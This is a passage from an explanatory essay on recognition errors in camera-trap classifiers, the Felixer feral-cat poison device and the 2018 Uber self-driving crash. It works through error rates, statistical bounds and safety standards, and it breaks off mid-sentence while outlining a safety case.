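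Fergus compared three such systems on 20,212 hand-checked British camera-trap pictures that volunteers had shared through the MammalWeb project. He made one of the systems, DeepFaune-UK, by retraining DeepFaune, a French model for European animals, and pairing it with MegaDetector.

| System | Animal pictures given an animal label | Empty pictures given an animal label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK | 99.4% | 29.7% |
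| SpeciesNet | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| DeepFaune | 96.5% | 11.3% |

All three systems rarely miss an animal, but their false-alarm rates differ a lot, and this matters more at a camera that mostly photographs waving grass. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures are empty and the rates in the table still hold. DeepFaune-UK would label about 99 of the 100 animal pictures as animals, but also about 267 of the empty ones, so only 27% of the pictures it labelled as animals would show one. For SpeciesNet, the figure would be about 60%. The true figures would be a little higher, because some pictures that show an animal were wrongly labelled empty in the reference data. Fergus checked 48 of his system's false alarms and found an animal in at least five.

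In the same test, DeepFaune-UK labelled 16 of about 17,400 animal pictures as "person", or about one in 1,100. Another 95 got no animal label because MegaDetector found nothing above the cut-off, sometimes even though the animal was in plain view. The rate of animal-to-person errors is probably an undercount, because the system reports a person only if there is no animal box in the picture. If MegaDetector drew both a person box and an animal box around the same badger, the picture didn't count as an error of this kind.

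For a machine that might hurt someone, the rate at which it mistakes people for animals is more important. This test can't measure that rate because Fergus left out all pictures of humans, which he didn't need to compare species classifiers. The iWildCam score doesn't measure it either, since iWildCam's labels are animal species and "no animal". MammalWeb does have a "Human" label, so the missing test would be fairly easy to run.

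The two-model design also makes it hard to correct the error when a person is mistaken for an animal. If MegaDetector puts an animal box around a crouching hiker, that part of the image goes to a classifier whose 28 labels are all animals. The classifier then labels the hiker as something like "badger" or "sheep", unless the user has set a confidence cut-off below which it gives no label. The classifier never examines person boxes, so a kangaroo mistaken for a person also keeps the wrong label.

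The rate of one in 1,100 may not hold in harder conditions. Fergus shows pictures in which both SpeciesNet and the original DeepFaune failed to name the right animal, and many were taken at night or show only part of the animal. A person half out of the frame at night should be harder to recognise too. Britain also has no wild monkeys or apes, which are surely the animals a camera is most likely to confuse with people. Someone setting camera traps in a chimpanzee reserve should measure the rate there before relying on the person label.

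### Thresholds and checking by hand

MegaDetector gives every box a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score. Fergus used 0.25 by default, then looked for the best cut-off on a separate set of labelled pictures and got 0.50. With that cut-off and a minimum confidence for the species name, his system labelled fewer empty British pictures as animals, but average recall across species fell from 0.866 to 0.813, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The search may have gone wrong partly because its pictures included no empty ones, so it couldn't account for false alarms on empty frames. A user would do better to label a few hundred pictures from their own cameras, including plenty of empty ones and some of people.

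DeepFaune has a second threshold, for the species name. Below it, the program answers "undefined", a simple form of abstention. The threshold is 0.8 in the program's graphical interface and 0.5 in its example script. On the British pictures, accuracy was lower at 0.8 (89.5%) than at 0.5 (91.4%) because "undefined" counted as wrong. An ecologist who plans to look through the undefined pictures anyway might still prefer 0.8.

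Most users do have to look at the pictures themselves, according to an evaluation of several camera-trap platforms that Fergus cites and contributed to. For his own test set, for example, an older version of MegaDetector proposed 20,988 boxes with a cut-off of 0.2. A manual review of every picture removed 774 of them, adjusted 225 and added 180 for animals that the detector had missed.

Many people save time by checking only the pictures that the software reports as animals. This finds false alarms but misses any people in the "empty" pile, so the user also needs to check a random sample of that pile. If 300 randomly chosen pictures from it contain no people, the share of the whole pile that shows people is probably below 1% (statisticians call this the rule of three). That may be good enough for a wildlife survey, where someone can correct a mistake a week later. But a moving machine acts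 before anyone can correct the mistake, and even 1% of a large set of pictures can include many people.

### Which remedies help?

Larger pretrained models help, but only with further training. Without it, a small CLIP model scored 11.0 at new iWildCam traps. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection for comparing image classifiers, is also a poor guide to which model to choose. Stevens (2025) tested 46 networks and found that it explained only 34% of the variation in their performance on ecological tasks. Fergus tried a newer base model with the same local training, and accuracy on the British pictures rose from 88.8% to 90.6%. The number of roe deer misidentified as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. But the newer model was no better on 1,850 pictures from contributors who, as far as he could tell, had no pictures in his training data.

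The evidence for collecting more data is less clear. Fergus trained his classifier on 42,719 cropped pictures and again on a random tenth of them, and both versions did equally well on the British test. A random tenth probably still covers most of the same cameras, so the result suggests that more pictures from familiar sites add little. The experiment didn't test the effect of adding pictures from new sites, which the Terra Incognita results support collecting. Both versions had a macro F1 of about 0.99 on familiar data but 0.84 on the British test, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed the drop.

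The usual advice is to retrain the model on local pictures. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local pictures. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), which followed 546 camera traps over time, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to performance at unseen sites, when ecologists mostly need a model that keeps working at their own. Retraining also now takes little computing. Using a tenth of the data, Fergus did it in about 22 minutes on one graphics card.

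DeepFaune named the exact species in 56.5% of the British pictures and DeepFaune-UK, the retrained model, in 88.8% (both figures count empty pictures that the system correctly left unlabelled). Most of this gain comes from the retrained model's more specific labels. DeepFaune, for example, has one label for all squirrels, so it can't identify a grey squirrel by species. When Fergus accepted such broader labels, the original model scored 91.4% and the retrained one 88.8%, though the difference may not hold at other sites. The extra labels also introduced new errors, including all 407 of those fallow deer labels, because the test contained no fallow deer.

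Retraining the species classifier does not help a system tell people from animals, because the classifier only receives what the detector has already boxed as an animal. Fergus's two versions shared an unmodified detector, and they raised false alarms on the same 848 empty pictures. Missing fewer people at a new site therefore requires improving the detector.

The easiest remedy is to use the camera's location. SpeciesNet takes the country as an input and rules out species that don't live there. Fergus ran DeepFaune without such a filter, and it reported a raccoon and a chamois in Britain. A location filter should have stopped Gemini from reporting raccoons in Australia. The user had set the location, so the software either didn't use it to rule out species or gave it too little weight.

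A filter can't rule out people, however, because people live everywhere. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a wallaby probabilities of 0.40 for raccoon, 0.35 for person and 0.25 for wallaby. Removing "raccoon" and rescaling the rest makes "person" the top answer, at 0.58. The software could also raise the odds of local animals, using the base-rate correction from the campsite example. If it makes wallabies ten times as likely relative to people, the top answer becomes "wallaby", at 0.88.

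But the same factor applies to every picture. A picture of a crouching person that originally scored 0.80 for person and 0.20 for wallaby would now score 0.71 for wallaby and be labelled as one. That trade-off may well be acceptable in a wildlife survey. A device that acts on the animal label needs a separate check for people, with a threshold that doesn't depend on the local wildlife.

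## The Felixer, a poison device that must tell cats from people

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that Australian conservation workers leave beside a track to kill feral cats and foxes. When something that matches a cat or a fox walks past, the device squirts poison gel onto the animal's side from up to 4 metres away, and the animal swallows the poison later while grooming. Feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's 30 extinctions of native mammals since European settlement, according to *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022), so missing a cat can leave native animals at risk. But a false match could put poison on a native animal, a pet or a person.

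### Four laser beams and a list of conditions

The older models identify targets with four laser rangefinders arranged in a diamond, not with the photographs they take. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the conditions for firing. An animal has to break both side beams at once. The top beam, 46 cm above the ground, blocks firing at anything taller, including a standing adult. The bottom beam blocks firing at animals whose bellies are less than about 6 cm off the ground, such as wombats.

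Most cats and foxes took 250 to 600 milliseconds to pass between the two side beams, and the software rejects animals that are much slower or faster. It also rejects an animal that walks past at a sharp angle, because the gel might miss its flank. If something breaks the top beam, the device won't fire for about a minute, in case a tall animal then crouches below it.

If any condition fails, the device only takes a photograph. Unlike a moving car, it can safely do nothing, so the earlier rule for braking is reversed. If a wrong firing is 1,000 times as bad as a missed cat, the device should fire only when the probability of a cat is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The rangefinder models don't calculate a probability, so they use narrow limits on size, speed and angle to guard against wrong firings.

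### The 30-month trial

For *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (2024), Pedler, Read and colleagues ran up to nine devices at a time in Sturt National Park, in the desert of New South Wales, from March 2021 to August 2023. The devices recorded 17,425 events. They fired on 292 of the 1,144 passes by cats. They also fired at one fox and, 11 times, at something else. They didn't fire during any of the 273 passes by people or the 2,389 by vehicles.

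The paper gives the device's accuracy on non-targets as 99.93%. That average includes more than 5,500 passes by small rodents and about 3,500 events with no animal at all, mostly blowing debris and moving plants, which are easy to tell from a cat. Nine of the 11 errors involved kangaroos (eight red kangaroos and one euro, a stockier species). The error rate for those two species was 0.7%, about ten times the overall rate.

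All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours and broke both side beams. A kangaroo in that posture can be low enough to pass under the top beam. The device also fired at a bilby, a long-eared marsupial about the size of a rabbit, after staff had dragged the track smooth to look for cat footprints and so changed the ground in front of the device. Pedler and colleagues don't explain how this led to the firing, but with a belly limit of only 6 cm, a small change in soil height could matter. The last error was firing at a tumbleweed that rolled past in a dust storm. The beams measure size and movement, and a tumbleweed can apparently match a cat on both.

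The rangefinder models had a strict "conservative" setting and a looser "standard" one. For the first 24 months, the parks service allowed only the conservative setting.

| Setting or model | Cat passes that led to firing | Wrong firings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20–23% | 4 in 979 kangaroo passes (0.41%) |
| Standard | 40–43% | 5 in 222 kangaroo passes (2.25%) |
| Newer model with camera | 44% | None in 601 nights of use |

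The standard setting roughly doubled the share of cats that the device fired at, and it made firing at a kangaroo more than five times as likely. Nine errors are few, but if both settings had the same true error rate, chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 70. (The cat counts for the separate settings add up to slightly more than the trial's total, so those percentages may be a little off.)

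Per 1,000 passes of each animal, the standard setting would fire at about 200 more cats and 18 more kangaroos. Whether that is a good trade depends on how toxic the gel is to kangaroos. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25 kg red kangaroo would have to swallow the gel from ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of such animals, so the standard setting looks reasonable in that park. But Rickards and colleagues give a far lower figure for eastern grey kangaroos, 0.29 mg per kilogram. One 8 mg cartridge would deliver that dose to an animal of up to about 27 kg, so a single mistaken firing could kill an eastern grey.

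A Felixer can miss a cat on most passes and still be likely to fire at it eventually, because cats come back. If each pass had an independent 20% chance of triggering the device, a cat that passed ten times would have an 89% chance of triggering it at least once. At 40% per pass, the chance would be 99%. In practice the passes aren't independent. One young cat that had broken into a fenced reserve passed a Felixer six times without triggering it, perhaps because the cat was too small for the beams as set. The device fired on the seventh pass.

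A failed firing can be worse than not firing. Some operators forgot to load enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released no gel. This happened to one cat with a tracking collar, which lived near other Felixers for another nine months, but none of them photographed it.

### Earlier trials, and Tasmanian devils

Read and colleagues had tested an earlier version at five sites in South Australia, mostly with the firing mechanism switched off. It classified 82% of 66 cat passes and all five fox passes as targets, and none of 269 passes by people. But it classified 11 of 62 poultry, 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos and 2 of 25 dogs as targets. One of the dogs was a pug with roughly the proportions of a cat, and the other was larger but had crouched below the top beam. Most of the wallaby errors came from one device where a rock blocked the bottom beam.

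In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (2020), Moseby, McGregor and Read put 20 armed devices in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres for six weeks. They decided in advance that success meant firing on more than 60% of cat passes and fewer than 5% of other passes. The devices fired on 33 of 43 cat passes (77%) and none of the 1,024 other passes, 30 of which were by people. The estimated number of cats in the paddock fell from 48 to 17.

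The Felixer fired at cats at a much higher rate in both trials than in the later desert trial. Pedler and colleagues think this is because the manufacturer had since made the software more cautious.

The device did much worse in Tasmania, where Rickards and colleagues tested it without poison, almost entirely on a looser setting. It classified Tasmanian devils, which resemble cats in size, shape and gait, as targets in 23.1% of 528 passes, almost half the rate for cats (48.1%). It classified spotted-tailed quolls as targets in only one of 507 passes. Quolls weigh about as much as cats, but they have shorter legs and often run past with their feet bunched together. Distribution shift can also make hand-written rules fail. The Felixer's limits came from measurements of cats and of the animals its designers had tested it on, which didn't include devils.

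Read founded the company that makes the Felixer and is an author of all four trials. In the desert trial, he and another shareholder took no part in collecting or analysing the Felixer data. The device photographs every event, which makes the counts easier to check, and the Tasmanian result did not favour the Felixer. A trial by people with no stake in the product would still be useful.

### What 273 clean passes can show

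To see how much the record with people proves, suppose that every human pass has the same probability p of a wrong firing and that passes are independent. The probability of no wrong firing in n passes is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

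p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, mentioned earlier for checking camera-trap pictures. For 273 passes, the bound is 3 ÷ 273, or about 1.1%, so the desert trial can't rule out that the Felixer would fire at one person in 91. If it fired at people as often as it fired at kangaroos on the conservative setting, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of not firing in any of the 273 passes.

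Adding the 299 human passes from the two earlier trials lowers the bound to about 0.5%, but those trials used different versions of the device. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 passes without an error, which would take about 275 years at the rate people walked past in the desert trial.

Even the 1.1% is too optimistic if the passes aren't independent. In a remote park, many of the 273 passes were presumably by the same few staff, walking the same tracks to look after the devices. Statisticians often correct for this kind of repetition by calculating an effective number of passes:

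effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of passes per person and ρ is the correlation between passes by the same person. Suppose ten people made about 27 passes each. If ρ is 0.1, the 273 passes count as about 75 independent passes, and the bound rises to 4%. If ρ is 1, meaning that a person who is safe once is safe every time, they count as only ten, and the bound is about 26%. Passes at one site also share the same ground and installation. The rock that caused most of the wallaby errors would have affected passes at that device, however many there were, but not passes elsewhere.

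The top beam is the best evidence that a Felixer won't fire at a standing adult, since an adult is far taller than 46 cm. The statistics matter more for people close to the ground, but Pedler and colleagues don't report anyone's age or posture. The crouching dog and the kangaroos on all fours suggest that a crawling toddler would be the hardest case. The one-minute lock should protect an adult who walks up and then kneels, but not a child who crawls in from the side. The child's shins might or might not break the bottom beam for long enough to prevent a firing. Researchers could test this safely by letting toddlers crawl past an unloaded device in photo-only mode, and a few hundred such passes would be more informative than 30,000 by adults on foot.

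### Protections that don't depend on recognition

The poison itself, sodium fluoroacetate or "1080", provides some protection. Skin doesn't absorb it readily, so a person would have to lick the gel off. Read and colleagues estimate that an 18 kg child would have to swallow three full doses of 12 mg to die, and a 75 kg adult 12.5 doses. Cartridges now hold 8 mg, so the equivalent numbers are 4.5 and almost 19. *Feral cat management tool*, the guidance from Australia's national programme on feral cats and foxes, adds that users may normally load only ten cartridges at a time. These hold 80 mg in total, about half the lethal dose for that adult but more than twice the lethal dose for the child. A smaller dose could still make someone ill. The dose limit works however the device classifies its target, but it protects a large person much better than a small one.

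Other rules limit how many people come near an armed device. In New South Wales, the EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires most users to complete the manufacturer's training course and get their cartridges from an authorised officer, who must first assess the risks at the site. Users must notify every landholder within a kilometre at least 72 hours ahead, and put up poison signs at entrances and every 5 km along public roads through the area. Individuals who break the order can be fined up to A$60,000. Victoria allows the device only on specified public land and by permit, according to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*.

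Toddlers can't read warning signs, so distance from homes matters more. The NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020*, which the 2022 order replaced, banned armed devices within 150 metres of a dwelling or within 5 metres of a public road. National guidance now refers users to the product label and local rules for these distances. Pets can wear Bluetooth tags that switch the device off when they come near. The tags work in any light and whatever the animal's posture, but they protect only the animals that wear them.

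These measures work together because the expected number of people harmed is roughly a product:

human passes × probability of firing per pass × probability of harm per firing

If people passed a Felixer 100 times a year, with a 1% chance of it firing on each pass and a 1 in 1,000 chance of each firing causing serious harm (all invented numbers), it would cause one serious injury every 1,000 years on average. Siting and signs reduce the number of passes, the beams reduce the chance of firing, and the small dose reduces the chance of serious harm. With a weak poison and a remote site, a regulator can reasonably accept a much looser limit on recognition errors than it could for a machine with blades.

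The guidance also requires at least two weeks in photo-only mode before anyone loads the poison. If the device wrongly classifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals as targets, it must stay unarmed. The test is sensible, but two weeks is short. Devices in the desert trial recorded just under four events a night, or about 53 in two weeks. By the rule of three, 53 events without an error only show that the error rate is probably below 6%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% would take 600 events without an error, or more than five months at that pace.

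The guidance is also unclear about whether the 0.5% applies to all animals together or to each species. On the standard setting, the Felixer would fail a per-species test on kangaroos, even though its overall error rate in the desert trial was only 0.07%. Errors involving a person, or a rare animal that passes twice a month, could easily go unnoticed in an average like that.

### Adding a camera

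Operators do a lot of work to make the device accurate. Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, describes watching a ranger in a Queensland rainforest repeatedly scrape the soil with a shovel until it was level enough for the lasers. The ranger had also built an aluminium stand for the muddy ground, added a larger solar panel and battery because the trees block most of the sunlight, and put the device on artificial grass so that rain wouldn't splash mud onto the sensors.

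The designers developed the original Felixer for dry country, and in wetter places it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. Reardon-Smith doesn't give error rates, but her account explains why the manufacturer added a camera with software that recognises cats. Operators must still train this software for each new environment, and they usually keep the device in photo-only mode for several months until it stops misidentifying other animals. A parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm". As with camera-trap classifiers, good results at one site don't guarantee the same elsewhere.

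In the desert trial, the camera model fired on 44% of cat passes, about the same share as the standard setting, with no wrong firings. But it ran for only 601 device-nights. The older models made 11 errors in 4,723 device-nights. At that rate, they would make about 1.4 errors in 601 device-nights, with about a one-in-four chance of making none. The camera may well be an improvement, particularly since the standard setting seemed more error-prone than the older models' average, but the trial was too short to show it.

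There is even less evidence on people. Pedler and colleagues don't report how many of the 273 human passes were in front of camera models. If people passed every model equally often, about 31 were, which puts an upper bound of roughly 10% on the error rate. The top beam could still protect people, because the national guidance describes the new camera and lasers as working in tandem. If a broken top beam still blocks firing regardless of the camera software's output, a standing adult is as safe as before. If the software can override the beam, the manufacturer needs to test the new model on people separately.

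## The Uber test car that never classified a woman as a pedestrian

Unlike a Felixer, a moving car must act to keep people safe. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian.

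The system detected Herzberg but gave her the wrong labels. Those labels led to the collision because of Uber's rules for predicting movement and for braking.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, radar, lidar and driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and this timeline comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The radar produced the first label, and the lidar produced all the others.

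| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
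| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged |

The car was travelling at 44 to 45 mph for most of this time. It had slowed to 39 mph at impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is not entirely consistent on this point, but it mostly describes a narrower limit. The software could recognise pedestrians elsewhere, but it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

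The NTSB doesn't explain why the lidar data led to these labels. Darkness is an unlikely reason, since lidar supplies its own light. The bicycle may have mattered more, because the software's fixed set of labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other") had no category for a person walking beside a bicycle. "Bicycle" was arguably half right, and it should have been enough to save her, since the car also needed to avoid cyclists.

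### How a new label erased her movement

Like the pipeline described earlier, the software used an object's label and tracking history to predict where it would go. The label supplied a likely goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated Herzberg as a new object. Working out a velocity takes at least two positions:

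velocity = (new position − old position) ÷ time between them

After each change of label, the software had only one position for her, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. If the new label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking across the lanes, from the car's left to its right.

Judging from the lane widths in the NTSB's final report, she covered about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, at roughly 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had moved almost 3 metres and had just entered the lane to the car's left. Extending a straight line through her positions up to then, which required no label, would have put her in the car's lane about 1.3 seconds before impact, close to what happened. At the 3.9-second mark the car was still 74 metres away,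 and braking at only 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance.

Losing the history explains only part of the error. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had kept the label "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, during which Herzberg moved about half a metre sideways, yet it still predicted that she would follow the lane. The goal attached to the wrong label apparently influenced the prediction more than this short history did. The NTSB doesn't describe how the software weighed the two.

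The label "other" caused a different problem, because the software assigned no goal to objects with this label. It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. That works for a rubbish bag on the median, but not for a person about to step into the lane. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking in that direction, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

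Discarding an object's history when its label changes can make sense, because two objects may have passed close together and the new label may belong to the other one. But the software could have kept both possibilities open, or kept tracking the object's position while classifying it. Such a tracker is a label-independent safeguard, because it can warn of a collision without identifying the object.

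### One second without braking

Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², or about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g), although police tests showed that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, was limited to 5 m/s³. If preventing a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and meant it to give the software time to check the hazard and find another path, or the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the second began, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account. If the danger remained afterwards, and braking within the software's limits could prevent the collision, the software braked. If that much braking could not prevent it, the software sounded an alarm and began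 to slow the car gradually.

On Mill Avenue, the suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, while the car travelled almost 19 metres. The alarm then sounded, but it is unclear whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber told investigators it had adopted the suppression because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, because needless braking can lead to rear-end collisions. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

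But the rule had a serious flaw. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a deceleration of

a = v² ÷ (2 × d)

The deceleration needed to stop rises as the distance d shrinks. An emergency, by definition, already required braking beyond the limits. If the hazard was real and stayed in the way, waiting a second at nearly the same speed could only make it harder to stop. The software would then never brake hard, leaving the operator as the only protection.

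In the earlier example of a car deciding whether to brake for a probable deer, each mistake had a penalty. Uber's rule also, in effect, set the same penalty for a collision at 18 mph as for one at 39 mph, although the slower collision has only about a fifth of the energy.

### When the car had to start braking

A speed of 44 mph is 19.67 metres per second. At a constant deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

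19.67² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27.6 metres

A car travelling at 44 mph needs 27.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and at a steady 44 mph it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. To stop short of Herzberg, the car would therefore have had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. This assumes a dry, level road, no software delay, no earlier slowing and brakes that reach 7 m/s² at once.

Uber's jerk limit prevented the software from braking so abruptly. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car covers about 25 metres in that time. The table compares an instant build-up with Uber's limit at the time and the looser one it adopted after the crash. The last column uses the speeds the car recorded, which put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency.

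| Build-up of braking | Stopping distance from 44 mph | Latest start before impact | Impact speed if braking began at 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 27.6 m | 1.4 s | about 18 mph |
| 20 m/s³ (after the crash) | 31.0 m | 1.6 s | about 23 mph |
| 5 m/s³ (at the time) | 40.8 m | 2.1 s | about 35 mph |

By the time the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to stop within the 7 m/s² limit, however quickly the braking built up. Removing the one-second delay and letting the software brake to soften the impact would alone have achieved little, because the old jerk limit would still have left an impact speed of about 35 mph. The software needed either much sharper braking or an earlier and better prediction of her path. When the delay ended, only about 3.5 metres remained, and even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

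The car might not have had to stop to miss Herzberg, however, because she was still walking. With instant braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the same point about 0.4 seconds later, and she would have been about 0.7 metres further on. Small delays like this matter in Volvo's simulations of its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. In the simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and speed, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

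Volvo has an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Its pedestrian braking had a stated upper limit of 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

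### The distracted operator and the company's failings

The official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

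An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. Four days later, at the same time of night, police placed an officer with a bicycle on the road, and a colleague driving the same car slowly towards her could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. That estimate seems cautious. Braking at 0.92 g, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, so full braking that began just over a second before impact could have stopped it in time. Allowing for her reaction time, the operator looked up too late to brake even then.

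The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. A better system can make this problem worse because it gives its human monitor less reason to keep watching, so the operator and the software were not independent protections.

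Uber had removed other protections too. About five months before the crash, it went from two employees in each car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help after the crash.

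Other contributing factors, according to the NTSB, were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee testing. The state did not require companies to submit a safety application if they kept an operator in the car. IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice.

The operator's job was to catch the software's errors, so a full account of the crash must include both the software's wrong labels and her failure to compensate for them. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its ranking of a "probable cause" above "contributing" factors shouldn't be read as a division of guilt. For preventing another crash, the ranking matters less than the number of separate measures that could have helped.

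### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- An object kept its tracking history when its label changed.
- The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if this could only reduce the force of a collision.
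- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while the car drove itself.

Uber also put a second employee back in the car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. It created a separate safety department and began building a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

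Uber then ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and that it predicted her path correctly and braked in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew which case the software had to pass. A better test would use many crossings that the developers hadn't seen.

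Uber also said that removing the suppression had caused no increase in false alarms at up to 25 mph. This may not hold at 45 mph, when the software has to react to objects much further away. The lower speed was itself one of the most effective changes, because it protects people however the software classifies them. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, a third of the distance it needs from 44 mph.

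### A hazard without a malfunction

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software was working as its designers intended when it discarded the history, ignored the "other" object and suppressed the braking, so checks for broken parts would not have found these faults.

ISO 21448 is an international standard for this kind of hazard. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019, after the crash, and the full standard in 2022. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a design that works as specified but isn't good enough for some situations, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

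Under ISO 21448, a developer looks for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, then sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer addresses known hazards by changing the design or restricting the conditions in which the vehicle operates, then tests the result. It
searches for unknown hazards with simulations and varied driving until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also keep watching for new hazards once the vehicle is in use.

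A person crossing away from a crosswalk was a known scenario. Uber's operators had met such pedestrians in Tempe, and the company trained its staff for them with motorised dummies. Yet its software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. To follow the standard, Uber would have had to fix this, or keep its cars off roads where it mattered until it had. Phone use by the operator was also foreseeable misuse, given the 18 earlier violations.

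The loss of tracking history might have been harder to spot from a list of road situations, but a simple test could have revealed it. An engineer could take a recording of someone crossing a road, randomly change the person's label every few tenths of a second, and check whether the predicted path stays roughly the same. Uber's software would have switched between predicting "static" and "along the lane", as it did in Tempe.

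### A safety case for the test car

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard from the safety organisation UL, sets out what such an argument should cover for autonomous products. The developer has to state its claims explicitly and support them, and independent assessors look for gaps. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for detecting pedestrians.

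For Uber's car, one claim might have been: "The car will not hit a pedestrian who crosses between intersections at night." The argument could have rested on three supporting claims:

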